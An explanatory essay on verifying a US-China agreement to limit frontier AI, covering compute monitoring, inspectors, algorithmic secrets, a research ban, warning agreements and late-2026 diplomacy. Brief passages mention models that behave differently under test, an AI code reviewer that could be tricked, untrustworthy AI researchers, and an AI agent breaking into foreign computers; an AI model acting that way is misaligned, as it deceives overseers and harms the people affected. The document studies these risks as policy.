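| Tests of finished models | Gains that permitted methods cannot explain | Models nobody hands over, and models that behave differently under test |

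Monitoring large clusters is the most promising of these options. A secret team might find a better algorithm using eight chips, but it would probably need thousands to get a much better model out of it, and inspectors would be reviewing the training code wherever there were that many chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at scale, which makes this check stronger. Missile designers faced a similar limit, since they could design a guidance system indoors but eventually had to fly it.

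The comparison fails if a state has a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists infrared satellite images, inspections of suspect sites and suppliers' records as ways to find such sites, since data centres buy many specialised components besides chips. None of these would reliably find eight chips in an office. Better algorithms make detection harder, because a secret site can then be smaller.

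Inspectors would have fewer researchers to monitor than chips, at least for now. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview them and track where they worked, and would place auditors from both countries inside selected organisations. One of its precedents is a centre that governments set up in Moscow in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. Rewards could encourage people to report violations. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

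Scher expects that criminal penalties alone would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Most researchers want legal jobs, and investors would leave. The estimate applies less well to a government that runs a secret project and pays scientists to break the rule. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed many people, and the convention that banned it provided no way to find them.

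Monitoring researchers will also matter less if AI systems take over the research. Anyone with a capable enough model could copy it and would need only chips to run the copies. According to Scher, one advantage is that governments can read everything an AI system writes without the legal objections they would face if they did the same to employees. But they could do this only for systems running on chips they knew about.

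If there were signs of a secret project, the draft would let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's own intelligence services to make up for this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, but no state has ever requested one.

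### Secrets that an inspector can remember

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is sharper for algorithms than for most weapons. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build them, but one who reads the code for a new training method learns the method, and a laboratory in the inspector's own country could use it within weeks.

The draft would require governments to give inspectors all the code and data for every run above 10^22 operations. It would require access to be logged and forbid inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they saw. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. He would prefer to have an AI system read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. The owner would then have to prove that the code under review was the code that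 ran, and the rival would have to trust that nobody could trick the reviewing system.

The computer scientist Mark Daley doubts that such filters can solve the problem completely. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he calls the property he wants "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can separate the proof of compliance from everything else and can check what the inspectors kept. Even narrow reports leak information, since a long series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them until it had better tools for analysing them. He expects a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the remaining uncertainty gives opponents at home a reason to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying.

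Daley was writing about limits on compute, where filterability is at least possible in principle because a tamper-proof counter could report the number of operations without revealing the method. A rule about methods could not be verified this way, because inspectors would have to see the method itself. Algorithmic research falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is in use almost everywhere.

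A complete halt would ease the trade-off slightly. If every country stopped training larger models, a stolen algorithm would have fewer legal uses and less commercial value. It would be most useful to a state that planned to cheat, or that expected the agreement to collapse and wanted to be ahead of its rival when training resumed.

### Leaders, followers and companies

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short should make an agreement attractive to Washington. By the rule used earlier for MIRVs, with a lead of half a year and a discount factor of 0.9, a ban is better for the leader unless a year of having the new system alone is worth more than about 18 times what the leader loses in a year once both sides have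 it.

The rule assumes that the follower does catch up. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the rivalry for good would not see the value of a six-month lead as limited in this way. It might also see no drawback to racing if it doubts that superintelligence is dangerous to its owner. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

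China would object, as the country that is behind usually does, that a freeze makes the other side's advantage permanent. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The draft would let both countries keep running their existing models, which would benefit the country with the better models more. The Soviet Union rejected freezes in 1964 and 1970 that would have left it at a similar disadvantage.

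The superpowers owned the weapons they bargained over, but the best training methods belong to private companies, so governments would have to make those companies show trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of American nuclear regulators, who station inspectors in every commercial power plant, but those inspectors work for the plants' own government. The companies would also lose the return on their research. In exchange, the draft would let them keep selling access to existing models, though customers would gradually have less reason to pay for models that were no longer upgraded.

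Most of the research also has ordinary uses. An algorithm that cuts the cost of training also makes translation or medical software cheaper. The draft permits work on particular applications and forbids work that raises general abilities, but the same technique can improve an application and raise general abilities, and its inventor may not know in advance which it will do.

### The case for a ban on research, and the objections

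Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons to do it here. First, algorithms improve steadily. At 3x a year, three years of progress would let the 16 unmonitored chips do in 27 days what would now take them two years (730/27). At 6x a year, they would need less than four days. Second, algorithms can improve suddenly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress, and inspectors might get little warning of the next such jump. Third, some approach other than today's neural networks might work with far less compute, in which case the thresholds would control the wrong thing.

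A ban on research would also move rivalry elsewhere, as Huntington expected of agreements against innovation. Under the draft, countries could still build chips and use them to run existing models, so they might compete over how many copies of a good model each can keep running instead of over algorithms. The Executive Council could respond by capping yearly chip production, which the draft allows. That would be a limit on quantity, the kind of limit states have found easiest.

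Surveillance of scientists is a more serious objection. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He and his co-authors reply that without an agreement, a handful of people in one company might control superintelligence, a worse concentration of power. That reply is weaker for readers who doubt that superintelligence is near or that anyone could control it.

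Precedents for restricting ideas are mixed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment of its creation, and that rule is still in force. American controls on encryption, which treated mathematical methods as munitions, held back private use only until 1996. Machine learning resembles encryption more closely, because its methods are already in textbooks and used around the world.

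Critics also object that the ban would stop work that could make AI safe. Researchers who study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, need capable models and often need to train new ones. Some also hope that more advanced AI will do much of the alignment research. AI companies such as Anthropic have made this part of their plans, and the ban would prevent it.

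Scher and colleagues answer that the technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, including training runs the ban would otherwise prohibit. Researchers could also keep studying existing models, and a long halt would give them time. They respond to the hope that AI will solve the problem by arguing that early systems able to do research might not be trustworthy themselves, and that systems capable enough to solve it quickly would be more dangerous to build.

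The exceptions would work best for testing existing models. They would be harder to apply to new training methods, because a method that makes a model more obedient often makes it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into commercial products. The technical body would have had to decide whether that was safety work or restricted research, probably before anyone knew the answer. How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. If it will take decades, the extra time would be worth losing some experiments, but if a few years of work on better models would solve it, the ban would delay the solution.

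A ban might also make compliance harder to check. The draft would stop the publication of prohibited research, and Scher suggests reviewing other papers before they appear. Outsiders learn much of what they know about algorithms from published papers, which are the source of nearly everything in Barnett's catalogue. A government that saw fewer papers would know less about how far its rivals could get on eight chips.

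### Lowering the cap instead

Governments that could not agree on a ban could cap compute and keep lowering the cap, which would not require anyone to inspect a method. The MIRI draft also allows for this. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is far quicker than ordinary diplomacy, although either the United States or China could still veto the change. Inspectors reviewing the medium-sized runs would also have some evidence of how fast algorithms were improving.

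If algorithms improved by 3x a year, keeping the draft's limits equally strict would mean dividing them all by 27 after three years. The ban would then start at about 3.7×10^22 operations. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would shrink from 16 chips to 0.6 of a chip, so owners would have to register every H100, and inspectors would soon have to monitor gaming computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try. A falling cap could therefore replace a ban on research for a few years, but probably not for decades.

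### Warning instead of a cap

Daley describes a weaker bargain under which neither the United States nor China would have to stop anything. Each country would declare any training run above an agreed size before it began, and monitors would check the declarations against records from the chips. Both would avoid some surprises and the cost of responding to them with an emergency programme.

Such a bargain suits rivals who are fairly evenly matched. Suppose state A has a chance *q* of making the next big advance first. Without warning, the state that gets there first gains *G* from surprise and the other loses *L*. A does better with mutual warning if

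*qG* < (1 − *q*)*L*, or *q* < *L* / (*L* + *G*).

B, whose chance is 1 − *q*, does better with it if *q* > *G* / (*L* + *G*). Both conditions can hold only if surprise harms the victim more than it benefits the leader. If *L* is three times *G*, both states accept when A's chance is between 25 and 75 per cent. If *G* is as large as *L*, no value of *q* satisfies both conditions. Overconfidence can also prevent agreement. Even if *L* is three times *G*, two governments that each put their own chance at 80 per cent would both refuse. Daley similarly thinks warning is plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last, and that a state close to a decisive lead would have no reason to join.

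Better algorithms also weaken a warning agreement, because each year a run below the size that must be declared would produce a more capable model without the developer's rival hearing about it. The damage is smaller than under a cap, since a warning agreement doesn't guarantee that dangerous models won't exist. Timing matters more, because a monitor who discovers a run after the developer has copied the finished model has, as Daley puts it, provided information and not a warning.

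Before any treaty, Daley would have laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists jointly test a monitoring system to find out what it detects and what information it leaks. The scientists who designed the monitoring for the nuclear test ban worked this way for two decades before governments adopted their ideas. Algorithms change too fast for that, so he proposes short rounds that the parties could revise.

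### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators might see new training methods, as the auditors in the MIRI draft would, but they would be there by the company's choice and could not forbid anything. Companies that coordinated the pace of progress would have to decide whether better algorithms counted towards it.

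On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not limit compute or research.

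The two governments had announced a dialogue a few days earlier, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the text. Each says the countries will exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI".

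The incident channel is a kind of warning agreement, but it covers accidents, not training runs. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named two further aims, sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Shared testing methods would help to show what a new model can do, but not how its developer made it.

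Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

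President Trump was still promising to oppose international rules that might stifle AI. He also said he wanted to sell China only older chips, so Washington was still trying to control compute by denying it to a rival. In Congress, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which would go much further than anything the two governments had discussed. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
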